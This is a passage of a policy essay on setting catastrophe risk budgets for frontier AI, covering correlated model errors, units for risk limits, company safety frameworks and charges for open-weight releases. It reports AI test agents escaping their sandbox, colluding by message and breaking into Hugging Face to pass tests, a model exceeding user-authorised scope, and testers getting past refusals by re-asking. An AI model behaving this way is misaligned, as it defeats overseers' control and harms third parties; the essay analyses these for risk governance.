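Redundancy still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took each group's majority vote. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. The worst single program failed on 10,469 inputs and the worst group on 419. Voting removed errors that only one member made, but it couldn't remove an error that two of the three shared. Voting can even do worse than relying on one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority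 vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many institutions rely on the same or similar models. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in 2021. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), they showed that a shared scoring system can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because it makes decision-makers' mistakes coincide. Each institution compares models on accuracy, without considering whether their errors will correlate with those of other institutions.

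Kim and colleagues simulated the effect in hiring. Each firm ranked applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview anywhere. When each firm instead used a language model picked at random from a varied set, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may simply have been unsuited to the job, so errors don't explain the whole gap. But applying to 20 firms with different models still gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances.

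### From ordinary errors to catastrophes

The experiments are good evidence against assuming that models fail independently, but they can't provide a correlation to use in a catastrophe budget. Almost all of them study frequent errors, often on questions with a fixed list of answers, and rare errors can be correlated to a very different degree. Estimates become less precise even when errors are only uncommon. For example, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested strong models from four companies as judges and cautions that its estimates for them rest on fewer errors.

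For rare failures, even a tiny correlation matters. If two models each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation r, the chance that both fail is

p² + r × p(1 − p).

If two models each have a 5 in a million chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that both fail is 1 in 40 billion. With a correlation of 0.39, as among the nine judges, that chance would be about 2 in a million. Even a correlation of 0.001, which would be too small to detect between two models in a test of 14,000 questions, would make both failing 200 times as likely as if they failed independently.

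Catastrophes also involve people, which could lower or raise the correlation. A biological attack requires an attacker with materials and skill, so a flaw present in every model may never lead to harm. But an attacker can also search for a method that defeats one model's safeguards and then try it on all the others, whereas exam questions aren't designed to exploit a model's weaknesses.

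## What a limit should be counted per

Dividing the 0.1% budget by 200 assumed that the limit should be set per release. A regulator could instead set it per hour of operation, per customer or per year. Changing this unit of exposure can make an activity look safer without changing its estimated danger.

Transport statistics show the effect. These figures are only a rough guide because they come from an undated table in *How safe is flying?*, a personal blog post on Learning from Dogs.

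| Form of travel | Deaths per billion kilometres | Deaths per billion hours |
|---|---|---|
| Air | 0.05 | 30.8 |
| Bus | 0.4 | 11.1 |
| Rail | 0.6 | 30 |
| Car | 3.1 | 130 |

Flying is twelve times as safe as taking the train per kilometre, but about equally safe per hour. The bus is eight times as dangerous as the plane per kilometre, but nearly three times as safe per hour. According to Traveller's *Air travel safety*, the airline industry prefers the figure per kilometre, by which flying is the safest form of transport, though passengers would learn more from the risk per trip.

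Two rates can also look comparable when they count different things. Evans, Frick and Schwing's *Is it safer to fly or drive?* examines a widely quoted comparison of 0.6 deaths per billion miles by air with 24 by road. The air figure is passenger deaths per passenger mile, while the road figure is all deaths per vehicle mile. A car that carries four people for a mile adds four passenger miles but one vehicle mile. AI developers could cause the same confusion if one reported incidents per user and another per conversation.

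A recent American study, covered in McDowell News' *Flying High, Low Risk*, gave the risk of travel per mile, per trip, per hour, per year and per lifetime. An AI regulator could also publish several figures, but it would still have to decide which to enforce.

### Four tests for a unit

A unit suits a risk budget if risk grows with the number of units, regulators can measure that number, the risks per unit add up to the total, and developers can't get a larger allowance by relabelling what they do. None of the obvious candidates meets all four conditions. In the table below, a version is an update or variant of a trained model, and a deployment is one model offered to one group of users. An agent-hour is an hour of work by one AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by itself.

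| Unit | Does risk grow with it? | Can regulators measure it? | Does it add up to the total? | How could a developer game it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Partly, but heavier use adds risk too | Yes, given a definition of a new model | Only with a forecast of how many will appear | Pack several advances into one model |
| Version | Weakly, since many updates change little | Yes, from release records | Only with a forecast, and versions share flaws | Split one release into many |
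| Deployment | Partly, as more users bring more mistakes and misuse | Yes, for public products | Poorly, since one flaw can affect every deployment | Put many customers under one deployment |
| Query or agent-hour | Strongly for accidents, weakly for theft of a model | Only from developers' logs | Yes, if the hours are independent | Do more work per query or hour |
| Unit of computing power | Roughly, at a different rate for each model | Yes, in large data centres | Only with a rate for each model | Get more ability from the same computing power |
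| Developer-year | Yes, if it covers internal work | The years are easy to count, the risk within them isn't | Yes, across developers and years | Move work to a new company |
| Calendar year, whole industry | Yes, with each further year of activity | Only with every developer's data | Yes, directly | Leave the restraint to competitors |

Queries are easy to count but hard to compare, because one may ask for a recipe and another may start a week of programming. Counting computing power instead only partly solves this problem. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports tests in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a practice company network. Raising the allowance from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The gains followed the logarithm of the allowance, so the danger from one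 more token depends on how many the model has already used on the task. A limit per model must therefore specify how much computing power testers should use, because a model that fails every trial at 100 million tokens may succeed with more.

### One release split into ten

Suppose a developer's new model carries a risk of 50 in a million, and the limit is 5 in a million per release. Launched as a single release, the model would carry ten times the permitted risk. The developer could instead launch it in ten stages, adding a new tool or group of customers each time. If each stage adds 5 in a million to the risk, all ten comply, but the public still faces a total risk of 50 in a million. If all five developers did this with every model, there would be 2,000 releases over the decade and a total risk of about 1%, ten times the budget.

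If the regulator responds by dividing the budget by the actual number of releases, developers can gain a larger share by splitting their models into more releases. If one of five developers turns its four models a year into 40 releases and the others still make four each, it makes 40 of the industry's 56 releases. Its share of the budget rises from 20% to 71%, and each competitor's falls from 20% to 7%.

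A better rule would give one allowance to each trained model and everything derived from it. The regulator would compare each update with the situation before the first version, so that small increases add up. Developers would still argue over when a heavily modified model becomes a new one, and their preferred answer would depend on how much of the old allowance is left.

Rules for spaceflight also have to define what gets its own allowance. The International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety recommends a limit of 100 in a million expected casualties per launch, and the same limit for each rocket stage or spacecraft that returns from orbit. A mission that brings back two objects thus gets three allowances, which is reasonable because each object falls separately and can hit someone. There is no similar physical reason to give two versions of a language model separate allowances.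 The FAA, the American aviation regulator, applies one combined cap to launch hazards, so a company gains nothing by assigning a risk to a different hazard.

### A yearly limit and the number of copies

A developer gains nothing by splitting its releases if the limit covers its total risk for the year. But if the regulator estimates that yearly risk only once, when it approves a model, the limit doesn't account for how many copies the developer later runs.

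In the example, each developer is allowed a risk of 20 in a million a year. Suppose one developer exactly meets this limit by running 10,000 copies of its model around the clock. That is 87.6 million agent-hours a year, at a risk of about 2.3 in 10 trillion per hour. The American limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours is about 4,400 times looser per hour, although an air crash is a much smaller catastrophe. If the developer then expands to a million copies with the same risk per hour, its yearly risk rises to 0.2%. That is twice the risk society tolerates from all five developers over ten years, but the approval would still list 20 in a million a year.

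A limit per agent-hour wouldn't have prevented this either. Each hour is as safe as before, but there are a hundred times as many.

### Matching the unit to the harm

The calculation assumes that every extra copy adds the same risk. This is most plausible for accidents, such as an agent shutting down the wrong part of a power grid. Agent-hours are a suitable unit for these accidents, just as flight hours are for mechanical failures in the air. But if most accidents happen when real users first encounter new safeguards, the number of deployments matters more. Similarly, counting flights is more useful than counting hours when most of the danger is in take-off and landing.

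Misuse risk can depend on whether attackers already have any sufficiently capable model, as in the earlier example of marginal risk, and more queries from ordinary users don't increase it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* therefore estimates harm from misuse per year, multiplying the number of attempts by their chance of success and the harm from each success. It then adjusts the result for how widely the developer makes the model available. Using the researchers' own illustrative values, public access to a leading model of mid-2026 would add about $68 billion a year in expected harm from cyberattacks. To reduce that to $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public access gives them.

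About 73% of the $68 billion comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware, which cause many small losses. The yearly total can therefore be large even when the chance of catastrophe is small. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, avoids this problem by setting its threshold per incident, at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

The researchers also assume the number of attacks grows from its present level in proportion to current criminal activity. If agents could run whole attacks on their own, the number might instead depend on computing power, and misuse would then grow with use, much as accidents do.

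Loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and escapes its restraints, can begin before the system is released, so a limit counted per release could miss it.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never intended to release. Agents running another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part. No human directed the attack, and the agents were mainly looking for ways to pass their tests.

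Under a limit per public release, the research model would have used none of the budget. The exposure also began well before the break-in. By OpenAI's account, an agent left the first unauthorised message for other agents on 12 May, during a training run, and an agent reached the internet on 26 May. The company did not link its agents to the break-in until 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only 7 to 13 July, so there is less outside evidence about the earlier weeks.

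The incident shows that the budget needs to include internal use, perhaps at a higher rate per hour, since OpenAI had reduced the safeguards for these tests. It wasn't a catastrophe, and we can't use it to estimate how likely one is. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* found that only internal use clearly stayed within its proposed limit for cyber harm, but that estimate covers people misusing a model and leaves out a model acting by itself.

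A limit per agent-hour that included internal work would have counted this activity, but adding up the hours would still have understated the danger. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but they exchanged messages, divided up tasks and pooled computing power from different tests. Multiplying an estimate of what one isolated agent could do by the number of agents would have missed what they could do together. Some hours were also riskier than others. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board came from those 198.

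### Reactors and sites

Nuclear regulators face a similar problem when several reactors share a site. Under an American safety goal, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death for people living near a "plant", which could mean one reactor or the whole site. Regulators' staff usually applied the goal to each reactor, partly because no site had more than three. Fleming (2011), in *On The Issue of Integrated Risk*, argued for applying it to the whole site, since people nearby face the danger from every reactor there. The choice matters more for newer designs that combine four to eight small reactors, because counting per reactor could let one station pose up to eight times the risk that the goal allows for one reactor.

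Fleming drew on a 1983 study of Seabrook, an American station planned with two reactors. The study put the risk of core damage, meaning serious damage to the nuclear fuel, at 230 in a million per reactor-year. The risk that at least one of the station's reactors would suffer core damage was 430 in a million per year. Each reactor would meet a hypothetical limit of 300 in a million per year, but the station as a whole would exceed it.

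Doubling the figure for one reactor gives 460 in a million, which double-counts accidents involving both reactors. The study put the chance of this at 32 in a million per year, about 600 times what it would be if accidents at the two reactors were independent. Earthquakes accounted for most of that chance. Adding up the reactors' separate risks also understates how bad a double accident would be. In one type of severe leak, a release from both reactors was about five times as likely to cause at least one early death as a release from one, because the combined dose could kill people who might have survived the dose from a single reactor.

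Fleming advised taking the numbers "with a grain of salt". The study assumed that an earthquake strong enough to break one component would break every similar one. The owner also cancelled the second reactor. The Fukushima accident of 2011 provided stronger evidence that reactors on one site can't be treated separately. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2021) lists among the accident's lessons that reactors and fuel stores on one site can affect each other, and that simultaneous accidents can strain shared equipment and emergency resources.

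In AI, the closest equivalent to a site is a developer, whose models share computers, security staff and internal software. A limit per developer-year can include failures that spread between models, which separate limits for each model can miss.

### Two limits at once

A limit per activity keeps any single activity from using too much of the budget, but it doesn't control how many activities there are. The space safety association equates its limit per mission with about one casualty in 50 years worldwide, which is correct if there are 200 missions a year at the full limit. With 1,000 such missions a year, there would be a casualty about every ten years, even though every mission complied. A yearly limit controls the total but would let one very risky launch use all of it.

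The Range Commanders Council's *Common Risk Criteria Standards for National Test Ranges* (2023), an advisory standard for American rocket and missile test ranges, limits risk to the public both per mission and per year. It caps expected casualties at 0.0001 per mission and 0.003 per year, so thirty missions at the full limit would reach the yearly cap. The cap per mission is the firmer requirement, though a range commander can approve exceptions. The standard accepts a yearly limit alone only for frequent operations whose risk is about a hundredth of the mission limit or less.

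In the AI example, the whole industry is allowed a total risk of 100 in a million a year. Under that total, the regulator could raise the cap per release from 5 to 20 in a million, which would leave room for one release at 20 and sixteen at 5. The developer whose model carries a risk of 50 in a million could still split it into ten versions that each pass the cap. But together they would use half the industry's yearly budget, and the developer would have to stop after the fourth version because it would have reached its own yearly limit of 20.

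The expansion from 10,000 copies to a million would also count against the yearly limits, if developers report their agent-hours, including internal ones, and the regulator updates its estimates. Minor updates with a risk below 0.2 in a million, a hundredth of the new cap, could skip individual approval and count only towards the yearly limits, but 500 updates at 0.2 in a million each would use up the industry's whole allowance for the year.

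## How current laws and company policies accept risk one model at a time

American missile ranges cap the risk to the public per mission and per year. The main rules for frontier AI have no equivalent of the yearly cap. They apply a standard of acceptable safety to one model at a time and mostly let its developer decide what "acceptable" means.

### Laws that leave the level of risk to developers

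The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. Companies can show that they comply by signing the Code of Practice of July 2025. For each model, signatories must identify the systemic risks, sort them into tiers defined mainly by what the model can do, and explain why they consider each risk acceptable. They must also judge whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable taken together, and they may not proceed with the model if they aren't. The Code sets no numerical limit and doesn't require a total across models or companies.

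The Code also lets a developer skip independent outside evaluation of a model that is at least as safe as one already assessed. This saves effort, but the second model's risk would still count against a risk budget. If the first model carries a risk of 5 in a million and stays in service, adding an equally safe second model brings the total to about 10 in a million.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally. The state can fine developers up to $1 million for each violation of their own frameworks, although *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear. The law doesn't specify how much risk a developer may accept, so a developer could comply by setting a high tolerance and staying within it. New York's RAISE Act, which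 takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on frameworks that developers write themselves.

### What the companies' own policies accept

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 required safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm before the company deployed a model with "High" capability. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 required a safety argument for any model that reached a critical capability level, and a company body had to find the remaining risk acceptable before launch. The test in Meta's framework of February 2025 was whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so the result depended partly on what rivals' models could do. None of the three frameworks set a maximum probability of catastrophe for all of a company's models combined.

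*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at the non-profit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

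Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company with no stated tolerance still accepts some level of risk through the safeguards it chooses, but outsiders can't easily dispute that level or notice when the company raises it.

The scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what companies do. They also reflect one view of good practice, since the criteria come from the framework by Campos and colleagues, and two of its creators helped with the scoring. Much higher scores wouldn't necessarily keep total risk within limits, because the framework has no step for working out one developer's share of the risk society will tolerate.

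Testing a single model can still prevent harm. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in September that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within the scope its users authorised. Withholding one dangerous model can save far more of a risk budget than an average release would use. But the decision covered only the public release, and OpenAI had already taken any risk from training and testing the model. The decision also left open how much risk OpenAI's other models posed together, and whether any of them shared the fault.

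### How every model can pass while the total fails

Suppose each of the five developers in the example independently decides to accept a risk of up to 20 in a million per model. Over the decade they release 200 models, each with an independent risk of 15 in a million. The developers estimate each risk accurately, so every model passes.

| What is added up | Risk | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|
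| One model | 15 in a million | 5 in a million |
| One developer's models, one year | 60 in a million | 20 in a million |
| All developers' models, one year | 300 in a million | 100 in a million |
| All developers' models, ten years | 3,000 in a million (0.3%) | 1,000 in a million (0.1%) |

The total is three times the budget, though nobody has broken a rule or made a mistake. Better testing wouldn't help, because each model's test result is already correct. At a risk of 15 in a million per model, the budget covers 66 models, which the developers release in about three years and four months. The 67th model takes the total over the budget but still passes the same test as the first.

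A limit per model can control total risk only if someone derives it from the total budget and lowers it when more models appear. In this example, the developers chose their limit of 20 without knowing how many models would share the budget.

### Anthropic's reports on all its models

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has gone furthest towards assessing its models together. In its earlier policy, it had promised to reduce the absolute risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026). The company argued that the danger to society depends on all developers, and that if careful ones paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to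 following alone.

A risk budget starts from the premise that society bears the combined risk. Anthropic uses the same premise to explain why one company can't guarantee that the total is safe, and its policy doesn't limit how much risk the company itself may add.

The new policy does require a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all the models Anthropic has released and the riskier ones it uses only internally. The first, the February edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), assesses the company's activities as a whole and rates four dangers:

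| Danger | Anthropic's rating, February 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI models sabotaging the organisations that use them | Very low but not negligible |
| AI models greatly speeding up research, including AI research | Very low |
| Help with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Very low but not negligible |
| Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Low, with substantial uncertainty |

Each rating reflects safeguards as well as models. Anthropic reached most of them by studying its most capable model, Claude Opus 4.6, and looking at others more briefly. This is a sensible way to find the largest risk, but it doesn't show how much risk the other models add.

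The report also does not add the four dangers together. It rates the risk from each as low, with a caveat about the hard-to-analyse effects of faster AI progress. Four low risks can add up to a total four times as high as any one of them. Simple addition might not work, however, because the sabotage that most concerns Anthropic would, if successful, raise the probability of some later catastrophe by half or more, for example from 0.1% to at least 0.15%. The extra risk might appear years later and in a different category, so a budget would have to avoid counting it twice.

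To account for other developers, Anthropic considers both the marginal risk of its own systems and the risk the whole industry would pose if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The second figure approximates the industry's total risk, but it assumes that every developer is equally careful. In the example, five developers that each pose a risk of 20 in a million a year stay within the industry's yearly limit of 100 in a million. If one of them poses a risk of 200 instead, the real total is 280, but the other four would each still calculate 100.

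### Ratings in words

Anthropic (2026) says on its web page about the policy that Risk Reports "quantify risk across all our deployed models". The February ratings are verbal, so they cannot be checked against a numerical budget. A risk of 1 in 10,000 a year might reasonably be called "very low", but it would use five times a developer's yearly share in the example.

The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) breaks the danger from misaligned models, those with aims their developers didn't intend, into a longer argument. It includes claims that models are "unlikely" to have strong covert abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment nobody has detected is "very unlikely", and that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists. Suppose these phrases mean a 10% chance of strong covert abilities, a 1% chance of hidden misalignment and a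 60% chance that the safeguards work. If harm requires all three to go wrong independently within a year, its probability is

0.10 × 0.01 × 0.40 = 0.0004,

or 400 in a million. This is twenty times the developer's yearly allocation, from one route to harm. To fit within the allocation, "very unlikely" would have to mean no more than 1 in 2,000. These numbers are invented, and Anthropic may have had much smaller ones in mind. But a reader who agrees with every phrase still can't tell which side of the limit the company is on.

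Some dangers are also missing from the ratings, and a total that leaves out a danger implicitly gives it none of the budget. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi found it odd that the August edition left cyberattacks out of its main dangers, though he understood the argument that an attack alone might not be catastrophic enough.

### What a company-wide view can catch

Reviewing a whole company can reveal problems that testing one model would miss. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen conversations and block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed that these classifiers had not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. The February risk report, published during this gap, had listed classifiers among the protections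 behind its rating. A blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that once Anthropic knew about the gap, it retroactively judged the danger to have been greater.

The fault was in how the company ran its systems, and it lasted through several model releases. Each of those models could have passed a test with its classifiers switched on. Company-wide risk totals can miss such gaps too, as the company-wide report initially did. The August edition covered an unreleased internal model, "Model 2", which Anthropic had no plans to sell and which a test at public release would have missed. It also raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low".

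Outside reviewers have questioned some of the ratings. The research group METR concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the February report didn't adequately support its "very low" rating for automated research. METR assessed the August edition in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold.

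Some reviewers rely entirely on evidence from the company they are reviewing. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked publication, though it made no redactions. A regulator that wanted to add up several companies' risks would need access that doesn't depend on each company's permission.

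### A threshold crossed by a company but not by its model

In February, Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research was a single model that could compress two years of past AI progress into one. By July, version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also covered the overall pace of progress. The company now considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. For example, if the computing power and efficiency behind new models normally combine for a ninefold increase in a year, twice the rate would mean two ninefold increases in a year, or 81-fold growth.

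In November, Anthropic stated in a filing to American financial regulators that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build. A day earlier, it had published a safety document judging that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this judgement uncertain. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) pointed out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns where the company's research is heading. A rule based only on the assessment of Mythos 5.2 would not have been triggered.

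Outside researchers at METR examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). They also concluded that AI couldn't yet make the most important contributions to training new models by itself.

Crossing the threshold has mostly procedural consequences under the policy. An outside organisation must review any Risk Report that covers a model above the threshold and leaves out important information. If Anthropic considers the industry's absolute risk high and relies heavily on its own marginal risk being small, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that oversees the company, must approve the decision to go ahead. Neither rule sets a level of total risk at which the company must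 stop.

Anthropic can also change the policy. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* calls it a plan of action and not a set of commitments. Anthropic uses a separate framework to meet its duties under SB 53. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, one critic, Nathan Calvin, complained that this framework has no binding provisions on internal use. If Calvin is right, the state's power to fine Anthropic for breaking the framework gives little protection against dangers that arise inside the company.

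### The case for judging one model at a time

The best reason to have a separate rule for each model is that someone can enforce it. A model has an owner who can test it, repair it or withhold it, and its release is a natural time for a regulator to ask for evidence. OpenAI knew which model to hold back in September. If five developers together exceed a limit of 0.1% on their total risk, each may have kept its own promises, and a regulator would have to choose which to stop. Developers also know far more about their own models than about their rivals', so they can vouch for one of their own with some confidence but have very little confidence about the industry's total risk.

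These are good reasons to keep a decision point for each model. A regulator could still add a second limit on each developer's total risk, because a company also has people who answer for its risk. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and a designated safety officer must approve every Risk Report, which then goes to the board and the Trust. A regulator could attach a yearly limit to that approval. The limit would also cover harm that a review at release would miss, such as harm from the missing classifiers or from a rapid speed-up in internal research. Poor risk estimates would weaken the yearly limit, but a limit per model depends on the same estimates.

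The industry's total risk is harder to limit because no single company is responsible for it. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether each case is good enough. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for this kind of oversight to become law. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had just delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, but that Amodei considered voluntary steps insufficient. He argued that a company that didn't follow safety standards could endanger the public even if most others did.

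Much of Amodei's proposal would still apply to one model at a time. Developers would assess each new frontier model before training it or using it internally, and regulators could block a model whose risk they found unacceptable. He also proposed that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model for research to improve its successors. Even if training took no time, a developer could then produce at most four to six such generations a year. Anthropic plans to start with a 14-day wait, which would allow up to 26. The rule would slow each developer down, but total risk could still grow if more developers entered the market or if each generation carried more risk than the last.

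## Releases that cannot be recalled and the spread of capabilities

Waiting periods and blocked launches work only while a developer controls its model. A company that hosts a model on its own computers can tighten the safeguards, ban a user or switch the model off. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that anyone can then copy and run, or if someone steals them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the result as a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. Users can also remove many of the developer's safeguards, though sometimes they don't need to. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, a published model, refused a few of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again.

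### Charging a model for its whole life

A regulator can charge a hosted model to the risk budget one year at a time, because each year the developer can still decide to stop. Publication commits all the later years at once, so the whole charge falls due on the first day. If r₁ is the probability that the model causes a catastrophe in its first year, r₂ in its second, and so on for t years, its lifetime risk is very nearly

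r₁ + r₂ + … + rₜ.

When the risk is multiplied by the same factor g each year, this sum equals r₁ × (gᵗ − 1) ÷ (g − 1). The table applies this formula to a hypothetical model with a first-year risk of 2 in a million and an allocation of 5 in a million.

| What happens to the model | Risk in year ten | Total over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted for two years, then withdrawn | None | 4 in a million |
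| Published, and the risk halves every year | 0.004 in a million | 4 in a million |
| Published, and the risk stays constant | 2 in a million | 20 in a million |
| Published, and the risk grows by half every year | 77 in a million | About 230 in a million |

All four rows start from the same first-year risk, so estimating that risk would not distinguish them. A constant risk uses four times the allocation over the decade. A risk that grows by half each year uses up the allocation within two years, and by the end of the decade this one model has used nearly a quarter of the budget for all 200 models. A hosted model whose risk grew as fast would also have used 5 in a million after two years, but its developer could then withdraw it.

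Uncertainty about the trend raises the charge well above the most likely figure. A regulator might see a 90% chance that the risk will halve every year, for a charge of 4 in a million, and a 10% chance that it will grow by half every year, for a charge of 230 in a million. The expected charge is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 230, or about 27 in a million. It would stay within the allocation only if the chance of growth were below about 1 in 220.

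The charge should cover ten years from the release date, even if the budget period ends sooner. Otherwise, a developer that published a model with a constant risk of 2 in a million per year at the start of the decade's last year would be charged only 2 in a million, and the other 18 in a million would count against the next decade's budget. Ten years is still an arbitrary cut-off, since a constant risk never ends.

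Hosted models need a smaller version of the same charge, because thieves can steal and publish them. If the chance of theft were 1% each year and the risk from a stolen copy stayed constant, theft would add about 0.2 in a million to the yearly charge. If that risk grew by half each year, theft would add about 2.3 in a million, which is more than the model's own risk in its first year.

### Whether the risk grows or shrinks

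Although a published model doesn't change, anyone can build better tools around it years after its weights are released. In SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* (2026), Drew Dennison, a co-founder of the security company Semgrep, described his company's tests of models that look for software flaws. He said the biggest differences came from software that points the model at the right parts of a program, not from the choice of model.

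Cheaper hardware could have a similar effect. The files of Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, take up about 1.56 terabytes, and one recommended setup needs at least 64 specialised chips. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* (2026) quotes Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, as saying that most people who hold such a model can't run it. Many more could if the price of computing fell. The best open model that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below the leader on a general index of ability, so hardware is a real barrier for now.

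The risk from a released model can also grow when an obstacle unrelated to the model weakens. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* treats a biological attack as a chain of steps and multiplies the chances of success at each step, given success at the earlier ones. A model may help greatly with planning while the chance of a completed attack stays low because the laboratory work is hard. If automation later raised the chance of completing one laboratory step from 1% to 10%, the risk from attackers using the old model would rise tenfold without any change to its weights.

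Defences can reduce the risk from models that have already been released, because a company that repairs a software flaw is protected against old models as well as new ones. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* (2026) reproduces a post summarising a study of thirteen American companies that received early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding such flaws. The companies disclosed about 120% more flaws than predicted from a comparison with 267 Chinese technology companies, but only about 40% more than predicted from a comparison with 26 large companies from elsewhere. Anthropic chose the thirteen companies, and the study counted only flaws that companies made public.

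Better defences may not stop the worst attacks. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* estimates about $68 billion a year in extra cyber harm, without accounting for AI that helps defenders. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the extra phishing, email fraud and common malware, the paper estimates that the total would fall to about $31 billion. If it prevented all the extra attacks of these kinds, about $18 billion would remain, nearly all from skilled break-ins at large organisations.

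An evaluator could learn which trend holds by retesting a published model every year, using the best tools then available, the same dollar budget, and targets with up-to-date protection. A rising success rate would suggest that risk is growing, and a falling one that defences are improving faster than attack tools. Records of how many people run the model, and of incidents traced to it, would show whether attackers have switched to newer models. Current tests can't show which trend holds. AISI's simulated company networks, for example, have no active defenders, so repeated tests on them would reflect improvements in attack tools but not in defence.

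The answer comes too late for the model in question, which nobody can withdraw, but regulators can still use it to correct the charge for the next one. Until they have several years of such results, the assumption that risk halves every year rests mostly on hope, and a cautious regulator would charge at least the constant rate.

### What publication does to the risk within a year

The table above gave hosted and published models the same first-year risk, to isolate the effect of time. Publication probably raises the yearly risk too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* takes the expected harm from a model that anyone can use through the developer's own servers and multiplies it by a release-condition factor:

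expected harm under a given form of release = factor × expected harm under public hosted access.

| Form of release | Factor | Extra cyber harm per year, central estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | 2 | $136 billion |
| Public hosted access | 1 | $68 billion |
| Hosted, with strong safety filters | 0.45 to 0.6 | $39 billion |
| Hosted, for vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
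| Internal use only | About 0 | Less than $0.01 billion |

The factor combines how many attackers get access, how much of the model's ability they can use, how fast they can work and how often they escape detection, plus an amount for leaks. For vetted access, the factor depends on the attacker. A petty criminal rarely passes an identity check, while a state can pose as a legitimate customer, so the researchers give states a factor ninety times as high.

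The researchers call these values "uncited author priors", not measurements, and offer them as targets that an auditor could test. The factor of 2 for published weights looks especially rough because it is the same for every kind of attacker, although a state that could already get access under a false name gains less from publication than a criminal who couldn't. The factor applies to expected harm, most of which comes from small crimes, so a regulator can't assume that publication also doubles the probability of a catastrophe.

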